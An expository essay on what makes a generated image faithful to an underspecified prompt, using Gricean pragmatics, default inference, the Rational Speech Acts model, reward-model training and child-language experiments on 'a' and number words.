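# What counts as a faithful image when the text prompt leaves details open

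## What a prompt leaves open and how faithfulness is judged

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written request, called the prompt. Researchers began building such systems in the mid-2010s, and by 2022 the best of them, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, produced pictures that came close to real photographs. People who use or compare generators want to know, among other things, whether an image is faithful, meaning whether it matches its prompt. Faithfulness is hard to judge because a prompt never specifies everything the picture has to show. Many different pictures fit the same words, and the wording doesn't indicate which of them the user wants. This is called underdetermination.

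### Where sentences can be silent and pictures cannot

A picture has to settle some details that a sentence can leave open. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, compared telling someone that a cup has coffee in it with showing them a photograph of the cup. The sentence doesn't specify how much coffee there is, how dark it is or what shape the cup has. The photograph can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing, at least roughly, all of these. Similarly, one can say that a yellow ball lies between a red one and a blue one without saying which side the blue one is on, but a picture has to put it on the left or the right.

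But pictures leave some details open too. *Explaining Depiction*, a philosophical paper on how pictures represent, argues that no picture can show something as simply a table. It must show a more specific kind, such as a three-legged table with a square top. The paper adds that no picture fully specifies a table's shape, and that a child's drawing of a house may leave the viewpoint rather open. It is hard to say in general how much detail a picture must have. A photographic image of a dog must usually show a coat colour, a pose and a particular number of dogs, but it can leave the breed unclear or crop out the tail.

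The generator therefore has to supply what the prompt omits. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DIMCIM*. They gave four generators prompts that name an everyday thing without describing it, such as "The dog plays in the grass", and used a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) to score which colours, materials, poses and other attributes appeared. All four generators tended to produce passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds. Some of them could produce glass tables and flying birds on request, so inability does not explain the tendency. For one generator with known training data, the skew in its output had a correlation of 0.85 with the skew in its training images. Flying birds were an exception, because they were fairly common in the training images but missing from the output.

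*GRADE* (2024) attributes the general pattern to how people write captions. They leave out what is obvious, so a caption that mentions a banana without its colour usually accompanies a picture of a yellow one, and the generator learns the pairing. Researchers are still studying how generators fill in such details internally. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), for example, uses prompts that deliberately leave open the number of people, the background, the viewpoint or the time of day. This work gives only indirect evidence of what people expect to see, because a generator's defaults may differ from readers' expectations, though the two presumably match for bananas.

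### Four pictures of a dog

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a dog", and the candidate images show the following:

- (A) one dog
- (B) two dogs
- (C) one dog and a cat
- (D) one dog with three legs

Assume also that the four images are equally sharp and well lit, and that the main dog looks the same in each apart from the missing leg. Image A then differs from each of the others in only one respect, so it forms a minimal pair with each. Which of the four are faithful to the prompt?

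Every image contains a dog, and the prompt does not mention cats or legs. The second dog in B relates to the word "a" in the prompt, while the cat in C does not relate to any word in it. The dog in D is missing a leg, and hardly anyone would think to ask for four legs. Some real dogs have three legs, so a viewer may be unable to tell whether D shows one of them or a badly rendered ordinary dog.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and defaults

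In everyday speech, "ambiguity" refers to several different things. Strictly, a word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, like "bat", which names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. A word is vague if it has one meaning with borderline cases, like "bald" or "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes both from generality. "Aunt" has a single meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, just as "dog" covers terriers and spaniels.

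People can use a general word and still expect something specific. In the encyclopedia's example, "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked. A customer served raw meat in a restaurant will protest that this is not what they meant, but the same customer at a butcher's shop will not. Since the words are the same in both places, the expectation must come from something other than the words.

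A default inference is a detail that hearers fill in as normal unless told otherwise, such as a dog's having four legs. Speakers can usually cancel it without contradiction, as in "a dog with three legs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, there is no consensus on which properties all defaults share, or on whether they count as implicatures, which are things a speaker conveys beyond what the words strictly say.

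Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, sorted the gaps in prompts. They argue from examples in this position paper and run no experiments. Some gaps are true ambiguities. In a prompt about a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard, either animal or both may be riding, and "three people holding a large book" could call for one book or three. They classify both how tall a "tall" person is and what kind of toy someone is holding as ontological vagueness. By the definitions above, only "tall" is vague, since "toy" is merely general.

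The defaults that a prompt leaves unstated may be endless. Prompts rarely mention that people wear clothes, where the light comes from or what the surface of a carpet looks like. They also leave out details that vary with place and culture, such as what counts as breakfast or which side of a car the steering wheel is on.

Implied objects are things that an event needs but its description leaves out. "A monkey cutting a cake" mentions no cutting tool, yet the monkey presumably has one, and "a wedding" seems to imply at least two people. If everything the prompt doesn't mention counted as an error, the knife would be an error just like the cat in image C. Accepting the knife but rejecting the cat requires some further principle.

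A prompt may also leave open how to depict the scene, such as whether to produce a photograph, a cartoon or a woodcut, and whether to view the scene from above or from the ground. The word "photo" in the dog prompt specifies the medium but not the angle, lens or exposure.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) counts any attribute that the prompt does not imply as an "attribute hallucination". Its examples include doctors consistently shown as men in white coats and wedding cakes always shown as white and tiered. This seems too strict as a test for single images, since a colour photograph of a dog has to show some coat colour even if the prompt implies none. The complaint is stronger when many images generated from the same prompt all share a detail that the prompt left open.

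### What the image is for

Hutchinson and colleagues also argue that "text-to-image" names a family of tasks. The phrase specifies only the input and output, much as "text-to-text" would cover both translation and summarising. Texts relate to pictures in many ways. A description gives what is visible, such as a woman sitting facing the viewer, while a caption may add her full name and birthplace. Some texts tell of a longer event, and the picture shows one moment of it. Even "a painting of a horse" could call for an image in the style of a painting, or for a scene that includes a framed painting of a horse.

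If they are right, faithfulness depends on the task, and the question about image C can't be answered until someone says what the image is for. A picture of a dog with a cat might be good enough to illustrate a story in which a dog appears, but a poor choice to put beside the word "dog" in a children's dictionary.

When the task is to depict a described scene, Hutchinson and colleagues see two ways to handle an open prompt, which can be combined. A generator can make the image as noncommittal as the text, ideally consistent with exactly the same scenes, by using blur, stick figures or a subject who faces away from the viewer. Or it can return a varied set of images that together cover the possible interpretations. They expect the varied set to be more practical in general, because verbal ambiguity is hard to turn into visual ambiguity. However, it complicates judging, because coverage is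 a property of the set and a rater who sees only one image cannot assess it.

Developers can also address missing details before generating an image. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant first decides whether to ask the user another question, then fills in whatever is still open with the most likely choice. *Lens* (2026) puts a rewriter in front of the generator, with instructions to add reasonable visual detail and to infer only what the input clearly implies. The rewriter then guesses the missing details instead of the generator. The image could be judged against either the original prompt or the rewritten one, but the user presumably cares about the original.

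### How people rate images

A faithfulness rating is a person's judgment of how well an image matches its prompt. In the simplest format, the rater answers yes or no. Raters for *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) were told to describe the image mentally, compare that description with the text, and answer yes if the two closely resembled each other. This procedure brings in details the prompt leaves out, since a rater who mentally describes image C will probably include the cat. Another yes/no format breaks the prompt into small questions, such as whether there is a dog in the image. A rater can answer yes to that question for all four pictures.

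A rater using a scale scores how closely the image matches the prompt. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, asked "How consistent is the image with the prompt?", with answers from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (consistent) and an option for "unsure". The meaning of a 2 on such a scale is unclear, so two people who see the same fault in the three-legged dog could give it a 4 and a 2. In a pilot with 200 image–text pairs, *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that more specific wording raised agreement on match from 0.07 to 0.26, which is still low on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wiles and colleagues obtained agreement above 0.5 in nearly every case with their scale, and generally higher agreement when raters marked each word of the prompt as aligned or not. But no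 word in the prompt corresponds to the cat in image C, so a rater marking word by word cannot mark it.

In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two images and picks the better one by whatever criterion the question sets. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), a project that gathered two million votes, asked in some tasks which image the voter prefers and in others which image better reflects the caption. The answers can differ if the less accurate image is the prettier one. Wiles and colleagues asked only about consistency with the prompt, and still found agreement below 0.5 in 6 of 12 comparisons between generators. Scores from their single-image formats predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time, even on prompts they had selected for high agreement. Some of that gap is presumably noise, and some may arise because the choice only ranks the images, so a voter who picks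 one may think that both are faithful or that neither is.

### From choices to a score

A reward model is a model that learns from many such choices to score an image for a prompt. The standard method rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the version for images. Write c for the prompt, x1 and x2 for two images, and r(x,c) for the score of image x. The assumption is that

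P(x1 preferred to x2 | c) = σ(r(x1,c) − r(x2,c)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner,c) − r(loser,c)). If 73% of voters pick image A over image C, a model that fits the votes well will score A about 1 point higher.

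The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every image's score for the dog prompt would change no prediction, so no particular score separates faithful images from unfaithful ones. The formula also doesn't record why one image was preferred. Image C might lose to A because it includes a cat the prompt didn't ask for, or because its composition is more crowded, and the model receives the same training signal either way. As *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out, developers train these models on pairs and then use them to score single images, with many kinds of preference compressed into one number. Only empirical work can show what reward models have learned in practice, and their training datasets are now large. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around 5 million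 pairs of images from more than 100 generators.

How faithfulness is scored matters beyond evaluation because systems use the same score to select images and train generators. In selection, the generator produces several candidates for a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring images more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Su and colleagues use one reward model in both ways, and *DiT-Reward* (2026) presents its own model as suitable for both.

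Both selection and training can turn a slight preference into a nearly uniform result. Suppose that 52 voters in 100 prefer image A to image B. A reward model that has learned this accurately scores A about 0.08 higher, so selection always picks A over B. In training, the result depends on the penalty weight β. For the objective that Su and colleagues give, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.08/β). With a weak penalty, say β = 0.02, those odds become about 55 times what they were before training, although nearly half of the voters preferred B.

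## Three accounts of a faithful image: true to the words, to what they convey, or to what the user wants

Voters may prefer image A to image B because it is more faithful to the prompt or only because it suits their taste. Which reason applies depends on what makes an image match its prompt. On the literal account, the image has to make the words true. On the pragmatic account, it also has to fit what the words would normally convey. On the intent account, it has to give the user what they wanted. These accounts differ on the four responses to "a photo of a dog", which showed one dog (A), two dogs (B), a dog and a cat (C), and a dog with three legs (D).

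### True to the words

"A photo of a dog" is a phrase, so it can't be true or false, but it is easily turned into a sentence that can, such as "There is a dog in this scene." On the literal reading, an image is faithful if the scene it shows makes that sentence true. All four images pass, because a scene with two dogs contains a dog, the cat makes no difference, and a three-legged dog is still a dog.

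Let W(T) be the set of scenes in which the prompt T is true, and W(I) the set of scenes that the image I could be showing. The literal account requires every scene in W(I) to be in W(T). Hutchinson and colleagues propose a stricter ideal for noncommittal images, in which the two sets are the same. If the prompt is "a dog", a sharp photograph of a brown terrier meets the literal condition, because every scene it could show has a dog in it, but fails the stricter one, because it rules out a black spaniel.

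The argument for the literal account is that it requires very little guesswork. Two people with different ideas of a typical dog can still agree on whether there is a dog in the picture. An image for "a monkey cutting a cake" may include a knife or a cat, though the prompt mentions neither, so nobody has to explain why one is acceptable and the other is not. Users who want particular details can add them to the prompt.

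Under this account, some very odd images count as faithful. A photograph of fifty dogs makes the sentence true, and so does a photograph of a football match with a dog just visible behind the goal. Changing the sentence to "This is a photo of a dog" might exclude the football match, since a photo *of* something presumably has it as the main subject, but then the verdict depends on how one paraphrases the prompt.

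The words alone also don't always settle what would make them true. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, points out that "He is in the grip of a vice" could be about a bad habit or a workshop tool, and that one needs to know the occasion to tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defaults gives the example "Everybody likes philosophy", where "everybody" might mean everybody who reads the encyclopedia. Similarly, in a prompt for a party with everybody dancing, "everybody" presumably means the guests.

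A defender of the literal account can use context to settle these points and nothing more. Fifty dogs may be useless to the user, but they don't contradict anything in the prompt, and a developer can measure usefulness separately. This position is coherent, but a user who asked for a dog and received fifty will probably say that the generator did not do what they asked, and a literal faithfulness score won't reflect that complaint.

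### What a cooperative speaker conveys

The pragmatic account takes the complaint seriously. An image must make the prompt true and also fit what a cooperative speaker would convey by writing it. The underlying theory is Grice's. He observed that conversation is usually a joint effort in which each person expects the other to contribute what the exchange requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims under four headings:

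- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice was unsure about the "no more" part of Quantity, since the maxim of Relation may already cover it.

Hearers use the maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond the words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, and the passer-by can expect the driver to realise this. So the reply conveys, without saying so, that the garage is open, or at least may be. For Grice, something counts as a conversational implicature only if the hearer could reach it by an argument of this kind, even if in practice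 they grasp it at once.

He also discusses the word "a". "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was the speaker's own, and "I have been sitting in a car all morning" suggests nothing either way. Grice prefers to give "a" a single sense rather than three. On his account, hearers infer that the woman is not a close relation because the speaker could have been more specific and wasn't. These examples concern whose woman, finger or car it is, but the same reasoning applies to number. "A dog" needs no separate sense meaning "exactly one dog" if hearers can reason that a speaker with two dogs in mind would have said "two dogs".

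### "No more than was said" and the normal case

The linguist Laurence Horn made this comparison with stronger words more systematic. A Horn scale orders words by strength, as in some, many, most, all. A speaker who chooses a weaker word suggests that the stronger ones don't apply. In *Scalar Implicatures and Their Interface with Grammar*, Chierchia (2017) describes a teacher who says she has graded "some" of the assignments, which conveys that she hasn't graded all of them.

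Some more informative words do not have this effect. In *Some reflections on scalar strength*, Horn (2021) separates scales of degree from scales of specificity, such as animal, mammal, dog, spaniel. "Dog" is at the basic level, which people most naturally use to name things. Horn suggests that this is why someone who says "dog" and not "spaniel" may imply nothing about the breed, not even that they don't know it. Someone who says "animal" when they could have said "dog" is more likely to imply something. So a user who prompts for "a dog" is not asking for a dog of no particular breed.

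Stephen Levinson's *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) sets out three rules of thumb that speakers and hearers assume they share. Green (2001), in a review of the book, explains them with Levinson's example of a small world of blocks that are cones, pyramids or cubes, each either red or blue.

The first rule is "What isn't said, isn't." If someone says there is a blue pyramid on the red cube, a listener infers that there is no cone or red pyramid on it. The second is that a simple description calls for a stereotypical example, so the pyramid is an ordinary one that rests directly on the cube. The third is that an abnormal description indicates an abnormal situation. If someone says that a "blue cuboid block" is "supported by" the red cube, the block is probably not quite a cube or not sitting squarely on top.

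The first rule limits the scene to what the speaker mentioned, so we expect only one dog. The second fills in details that nobody mentioned, such as the dog's four legs. Horn illustrates the contrast with two examples. If we hear that Robin drew a rectangle, we infer that it was not a square, but if we hear that Robin drew a triangle, we tend to imagine one with equal sides. A likely reason is that English has an everyday word for a rectangle with equal sides but none for a triangle with equal sides.

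On the pragmatic account, image A is faithful and images B and D are not. Image C is harder to judge because it includes a cat that the prompt does not mention. The exhaustive reading rules out anything unmentioned, so it would exclude the cat, like the cone in the world of blocks. But the inference about the cone relied on a short list of shapes that everyone had in mind, and there is no such list for photographs of dogs.

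The first rule, applied without limit, would also remove the knife from the monkey's cake. The second rule would put it back, but according to Green, Levinson gives the first rule priority when the two clash. The sensible solution is to apply the first rule only to things the speaker could have been expected to mention. The knife is obvious, so people rarely mention it, but they would normally mention a second dog. They would probably mention a cat too, which counts against C, though less clearly.

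Theorists also dispute whether defaults exist. Levinson thinks certain expressions carry them in general, though special circumstances can block them. Others, including Dan Sperber, Deirdre Wilson and Robyn Carston, reject defaults and think that hearers infer such details from the context each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the experimental evidence as nuanced, with some room for automatic inferences but more reasoning than theorists first assumed. The dispute matters for image D because, if hearers work from context, a user who types "a photo of a dog" on the website of a clinic that fits artificial legs may not convey that the dog has four legs.

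### Cancelling an implicature

Someone can say "I saw a dog, in fact two" without contradiction, because "in fact two" cancels the suggestion that there was only one dog. "I saw a dog, in fact none" is a contradiction. Other examples of cancellation are "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do", from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, and "Three boys left, perhaps even four", from *At least some Determiners aren't Determiners*, a paper on number words.

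The suggestion can be cancelled, which is evidence that it is not part of the meaning. If "a dog" meant "exactly one dog", adding "in fact two" would contradict it. As Grice puts it, what a speaker says can be true while what they implicate is false. He notes that context can also cancel an implicature, without an explicit addition.

This means that an image can fail to two different degrees on the pragmatic account. The prompt is false of a photograph of an empty lawn, whereas image B conflicts only with what the prompt conveys and still makes it true, so a rater could reasonably mark B down less.

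The test has limits, however. Users can cancel the expectation of four legs as easily as the expectation of one dog, so the test does not distinguish the two kinds of inference. Some implicatures are also hard to withdraw. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on defaults, Fred asks whether Wilma's piano recital was a success, and she replies that lots of people left before the end. She would struggle to deny afterwards that she meant it went badly. The test also does not measure how strongly people expect one dog; that takes experiments on "a", "some" and number words.

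On Levinson's theory, as Green describes it, some default inferences help determine what a sentence says, for example by narrowing a general word. If that is right, we can't always finish the literal test of whether an image makes the prompt true before starting the pragmatic test of whether it fits what the prompt conveys.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Acts model in 2012 to express this sort of reasoning as probabilities. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) report in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* that related Bayesian models have since explained vagueness, non-literal language and several forms of implicature. In Frank and Goodman's model, a speaker sees a scene s and picks a message u, and a listener hears u and guesses s.

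The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only which messages are true of which scenes and how likely each scene was beforehand:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true of s, and 0 otherwise.

P(s) is the prior, meaning the probability of the scene before anyone speaks. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one scales the results until they add up to 1. The speaker then favours messages that would lead the literal listener to the right scene without costing much effort:

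S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L0(s | u) − cost(u)]).

The number α is the speaker's rationality. The higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best message. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons back from the message to the scenes that would have prompted it:

L1(s | u) ∝ S(u | s) × P(s).

Suppose there are two equally likely scenes, one with one dog and one with two. The speaker can say "a dog", which is true of both, or "two dogs", which is true only of the second. The messages take the same effort to say, and α is 1.

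1. On hearing "a dog", the literal listener gives each scene a probability of 1/2. On hearing "two dogs", the literal listener is certain that there are two.
2. A speaker who sees one dog can truthfully say only "a dog". A speaker who sees two gives "a dog" a weight of 1/2 and "two dogs" a weight of 1, and so says "a dog" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
3. On hearing "a dog", the pragmatic listener compares 1 for the one-dog scene with 1/3 for the two-dog scene. The probability of one dog is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

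When α is 4, the weight of "a dog" for a speaker who sees two dogs falls to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so that speaker says "a dog" only 1/17 of the time. The probability that the pragmatic listener assigns to one dog then rises to 17/18, or about 94%. These figures illustrate the inference and are not estimates of what real people believe.

Defaults come from the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 dogs in 100 have four legs, and that the possible messages are "a dog" and "a three-legged dog". On hearing "a dog", the literal listener assigns four legs a probability of 99%. With α at 1, the pragmatic listener raises this to about 99.99%, because someone who saw a three-legged dog would nearly always have said so. In the earlier example, the literal listener had no preference, so the whole inference came from comparing "a dog" with "two dogs". Here most of the preference for four legs comes from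 the prior, and comparing the messages strengthens it.

The prior can also work against the inference that there is only one dog. If two-dog scenes are four times as common as one-dog scenes, as they might be at a dog show, the pragmatic listener who hears "a dog" assigns only a 36% probability to there being one dog.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which messages the speaker can choose from. If we add "exactly one dog" to the list with no extra penalty, and return to equally likely scenes and α at 1, a speaker who sees one dog says "a dog" with probability 1/3, the same as a speaker who sees two. The pragmatic listener who hears "a dog" then gives one dog a probability of only 1/2, so the inference disappears. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Penalizing the longer phrase helps somewhat. If the penalty halves the weight the speaker gives that phrase, the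 listener's probability for one dog rises to 3/5.

Unmentioned objects raise a similar problem. If "a dog and a cat" is on the list, the listener who hears "a dog" will infer that there is no cat. If "a dog on grass" is on the list, the same calculation implies that there is no grass, which seems wrong for a photograph of a dog.

Tsvilodub and colleagues note that researchers often write these lists of alternatives by hand, which makes the models hard to apply to open-ended language. They had language models propose the alternatives in three case studies, on picking out objects, unusual phrasings and Gricean implicatures. The proposals suited the purpose well. When the language models had to evaluate alternatives, they did better at intuitive judgments than at theoretical or formal measures. None of the case studies involved image prompts, so they are only modest evidence that the method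 could calculate what "a photo of a dog" conveys.

Defenders of the pragmatic account can reply that people manage without a complete list. Most people would presumably agree that a second dog is worth mentioning and that grass is not. This reply seems right for clear cases, but it suggests that the account will be least reliable for unclear ones like the cat.

### Is a prompt a description or a request?

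In the model, the speaker has seen a scene and reports it. Someone who types "a photo of a dog" into a generator usually wants a picture of a scene they haven't seen. The wording alone doesn't settle whether the phrase is a report or a request, since the same words could caption a photo in an album or order one at a shop counter.

Grice's theory is mainly about statements. He admits that he framed the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and that they need to be broadened to cover talk that directs what other people do. When one of his literary examples was an imperative, he replaced it with a statement to avoid complications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that what people convey by issuing imperatives falls outside his definition of implicature but resembles implicature in many important ways.

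One difference is in how to explain what someone leaves out. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, but in reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it conveys that the speaker doesn't know. In a request, leaving something out can similarly convey that the user doesn't mind. A user who doesn't specify a dog's breed probably doesn't mind which breed it is. A user who doesn't mention a second dog may not want one, or may not mind.

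In an example from Chierchia that is closer to a request, Mary mentions wine or dessert to her guest John, which plausibly conveys that he is not required or expected to bring both. If John brings both, he has hardly done anything wrong. By analogy, "a dog" may convey that the user doesn't need two dogs, which is weaker than conveying that there must not be two.

To build this into the model, we can replace scenes with wishes. Suppose the user is equally likely to want exactly one dog, to want exactly two, or not to mind. Suppose also that "a dog" fits all three wishes and "two dogs" fits only the second. With equal costs and α at 1, the pragmatic listener who hears "a dog" assigns probability 4/9 to wanting one, 4/9 to not minding and 1/9 to wanting two. Image A therefore satisfies the user with probability 8/9, and image B with probability 5/9. A is still the better choice, but B is more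 likely than not to be acceptable, whereas a two-dog scene had a probability of only 1/4 in the original example.

Someone who thinks B is unfaithful can answer that the user can't easily take the second dog out of the photograph, whereas Mary can put the dessert in the fridge. Grice's own comparisons with practical help support this answer. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects to receive four, not two or six. Someone who needs a spoon does not expect a trick one made of rubber. A user perhaps sees a dog with a missing leg the same way. A person mixing ingredients does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, even though it might be useful later.

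Treating prompts as requests also changes the prior, which then depends on how often people want a kind of picture rather than how often the scene occurs. Dragons are an extreme case, because people want pictures of them even though they don't exist.

### What the user wants

The intent account judges an image by what the user needs, just as Grice's examples of practical help judge help by what the other person needs. On the strongest version of this account, a prompt is only a means to an end, and an image that follows every word and every convention still fails if it is no use to the user. The same prompt can therefore have different correct images for different users. Image A suits the children's dictionary. A vet preparing a leaflet on life after an amputation may type the same words and want image D, and a pet-sitting business that also takes cats might prefer image C.

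The pragmatic account can partly match the intent account, because hearers use context to work out an implicature. If the generator has the vet's leaflet, the pragmatic account may also favour D. The two accounts differ when the user wants something that nobody could work out. A user who types "a dog" while privately hoping for a spaniel has not conveyed that hope.

| Image | Literal account | Pragmatic account | Intent account |
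|---|---|---|---|
| A: one dog | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful for the dictionary, not for the leaflet |
| B: two dogs | Faithful | Unfaithful if the user would have said "two dogs"; less clear for a request | Depends on whether the user minds |
| C: a dog and a cat | Faithful | Unfaithful on the exhaustive reading, otherwise debatable | Faithful for the pet-sitting business |
| D: a dog with three legs | Faithful | Unfaithful unless the context suggests otherwise | Faithful for the leaflet, not for the dictionary |

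The accounts also differ on typing errors. Suppose a user who wants a dog types "a photo of a god" and receives a picture of Zeus. The image is faithful on the literal account and unfaithful on the intent account. On the pragmatic account, its faithfulness depends on whether a sensible reader would have spotted the slip.

The main objection to the intent account is that a rater who has only the prompt and the image may be unable to apply it, since neither mentions the leaflet. Asking the user doesn't always help, because many users probably have no definite picture in mind until they see some candidates, and they may end up preferring one they would never have asked for. Their answer then shows what they like now, which may differ from what they wanted when they wrote the prompt.

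Supporters of the intent account can reply that a standard may be correct even when it is hard to check. In practice, there is often evidence of what the user wants beyond the prompt, such as the document the picture is for or the changes the user asks for next. When there is only the prompt, the best guess is what most people who write those words want, which brings the intent account close to the pragmatic one.

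But if the user who hoped for a spaniel receives a handsome terrier, the image fails on the intent account, even though no reader of the prompt could have guessed better. It seems more natural to say that the image is faithful to the prompt but disappointing to the user. Automatic benchmarks such as GenEval score images without consulting a user, so they can measure only faithfulness to the prompt.

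## Experiments on number and quantity words with pictures

A benchmark that scores images without user input relies on assumptions about what a prompt conveys, such as whether "a photo of a dog" rules out image B, which shows two dogs. Theorists mostly support claims of this kind with their own judgments about sentences, and the predictions of the Rational Speech Acts model depend heavily on its assumptions, but experiments can show what people accept.

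In most of these experiments, participants see a picture and judge whether a sentence describes it. Someone who rates a generated image does the reverse, judging whether the picture fits a given prompt. Fewer experiments start from the words, and these are the better guide to image B.

### "Some" when "all" is true

Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, tested 20 adults and 20 children aged five and six in Cambridge. The participants helped a cartoon character called Mr Caveman learn English. In one animation, a mouse carried off all five carrots on the screen and none of the pumpkins. The experimenter asked what the mouse had picked up, and Mr Caveman answered that it had picked up "some of the carrots". The participants then said whether he was right.

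His answer is true but underinformative, meaning he could have said something stronger that was also true. The adults objected every time, but the children objected only 26% of the time, although they made almost no mistakes with sentences that were plainly false or fully informative. Most of the 20 children answered consistently, with 13 accepting at least five of the six sentences with "some" and 4 rejecting at least five.

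About 12% of the adults' objections were indirect, usually a "yes" followed by a correction, such as "yes, he picked up all of them". No adult responded to a false sentence this way. Katsos and Bishop also cite earlier tests in which adults read "Some of John's friends are linguists", followed by either "In fact all of them are" or "In fact none of them are". They rated the version with "all" as more coherent than the version with "none", but less coherent than an ordinary pair of sentences. This supports the idea that conflicting with an implicature is a lesser fault than being false.

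But an objection doesn't prove that the listener drew an inference. As Katsos and Bishop point out, someone who has watched the mouse take every carrot can object to "some" just by noticing that "all" would have been a better word, without concluding from "some" that any carrots were left. Similarly, a person rating image B may mark it down because "two dogs" would describe it better, without having expected only one dog when they read the prompt.

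### Is "two" exactly two?

People treat number words more strictly than "some". Pearson, Khan and Snedeker (2010), in *Even more evidence for the emptiness of plurality*, describe a test by Huang, Spelke and Snedeker. Adults and children aged two and three saw a box with one cookie, a box with three cookies and a covered box. The experimenter asked for "the box with two cookies", and both groups chose the covered box. If "two" literally meant "at least two", and the upper limit were only an implicature, they could have dropped the implicature and handed over the box with three. In a follow-up with "some", people did drop the implicature in the same set-up.

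Researchers disagree about whether "two" means "exactly two" or "at least two". On the second view, hearers add the upper limit because the speaker didn't say "three". Marušič, Žaucer and colleagues (2020), in *Do children derive exact meanings pragmatically*, give examples that complicate any simple answer. If each student *read* twelve books, we usually understand exactly twelve. If each student *must read* twelve, we understand at least twelve, and if each *is allowed to read* twelve, at most twelve. Some theorists therefore treat number words as ambiguous, and others give them a basic meaning weaker than all three of these readings.

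Very young children treat number words as exact at an age when they fail many tests of implicature. This seemed to settle the dispute in favour of exact meanings, since implicature apparently couldn't be the source. Marušič and colleagues think that later findings have weakened this argument. Children do draw implicatures when the stronger word is fresh in their minds, for example after judging a series of sentences with "all". Children who have learned "one" also tend to know something about "two", so they may already have a stronger word to compare "one" with.

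The dispute affects why people would judge an image unfaithful more than whether they would. Suppose a user asks for two dogs and gets three. If "two" means "exactly two", the image contradicts the literal meaning of the prompt. If the upper limit is an implicature, the image fits the literal meaning and conflicts only with what the prompt implies. Most people would probably reject the image either way.

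### "A dog" when there are two dogs

The dog prompt contains "a", not "one", and children treat the two words differently. Barner, Chow and Yang showed this in 2009 by asking children yes/no questions about objects in front of them. Marchand and Barner (2019), in *The Acquisition of French Un*, reanalysed the answers of 31 English-speaking children, whose average age was three years and nine months. When there were two objects and the question used "a", as in "Is there a strawberry on the plate?", the children said yes 78% of the time. When asked about "one strawberry", even two-year-olds who had learned what "one" means said no to two strawberries.

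So the children's answers match what the literal account implies about image B. But the people who rate images are adults, and Marušič and colleagues report, without giving a percentage, that adults systematically said no in the same task.

That result is surprising. Marušič and colleagues note that a parent of three can answer "Do you have a child?" with "Yes, I have three", and Marchand and Barner find it fairly natural to say that there is a fork in a bag that holds two. The adults may have thought that the exact quantity mattered because the original task mixed questions about "a" with questions about "one", "two", "some", "most" and "all". Their answers are therefore fairly weak evidence that "there is a dog" sounds wrong when there are two.

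Marušič and colleagues also ran a new test, with statements in place of questions. They recruited 50 English-speaking children aged four and five in San Diego. A puppet described a creature that had one, two or four objects, and the children said whether she had "said it well" or made a mistake. Some of the children heard "a" and the others heard number words. They accepted the descriptions at these rates:

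| What the puppet said | One object shown | Two or four objects shown |
|---|---|---|
| "The Blicket has a button" | 67% | 35.9% |
| "The Blicket has one button" | 88.9% | 3.5% |

The children accepted "a" for the larger sets about ten times as often as they accepted "one", but the 35.9% rate for "a" is far below the 78% in the question task. These children were older, and the researchers had grouped the trials to draw attention to number. Children may also interpret statements more strictly than questions. The 67% in the first row is surprisingly low too, since "a button" accurately describes one button. Some children may have disliked the sentence for reasons unrelated to the number of objects.

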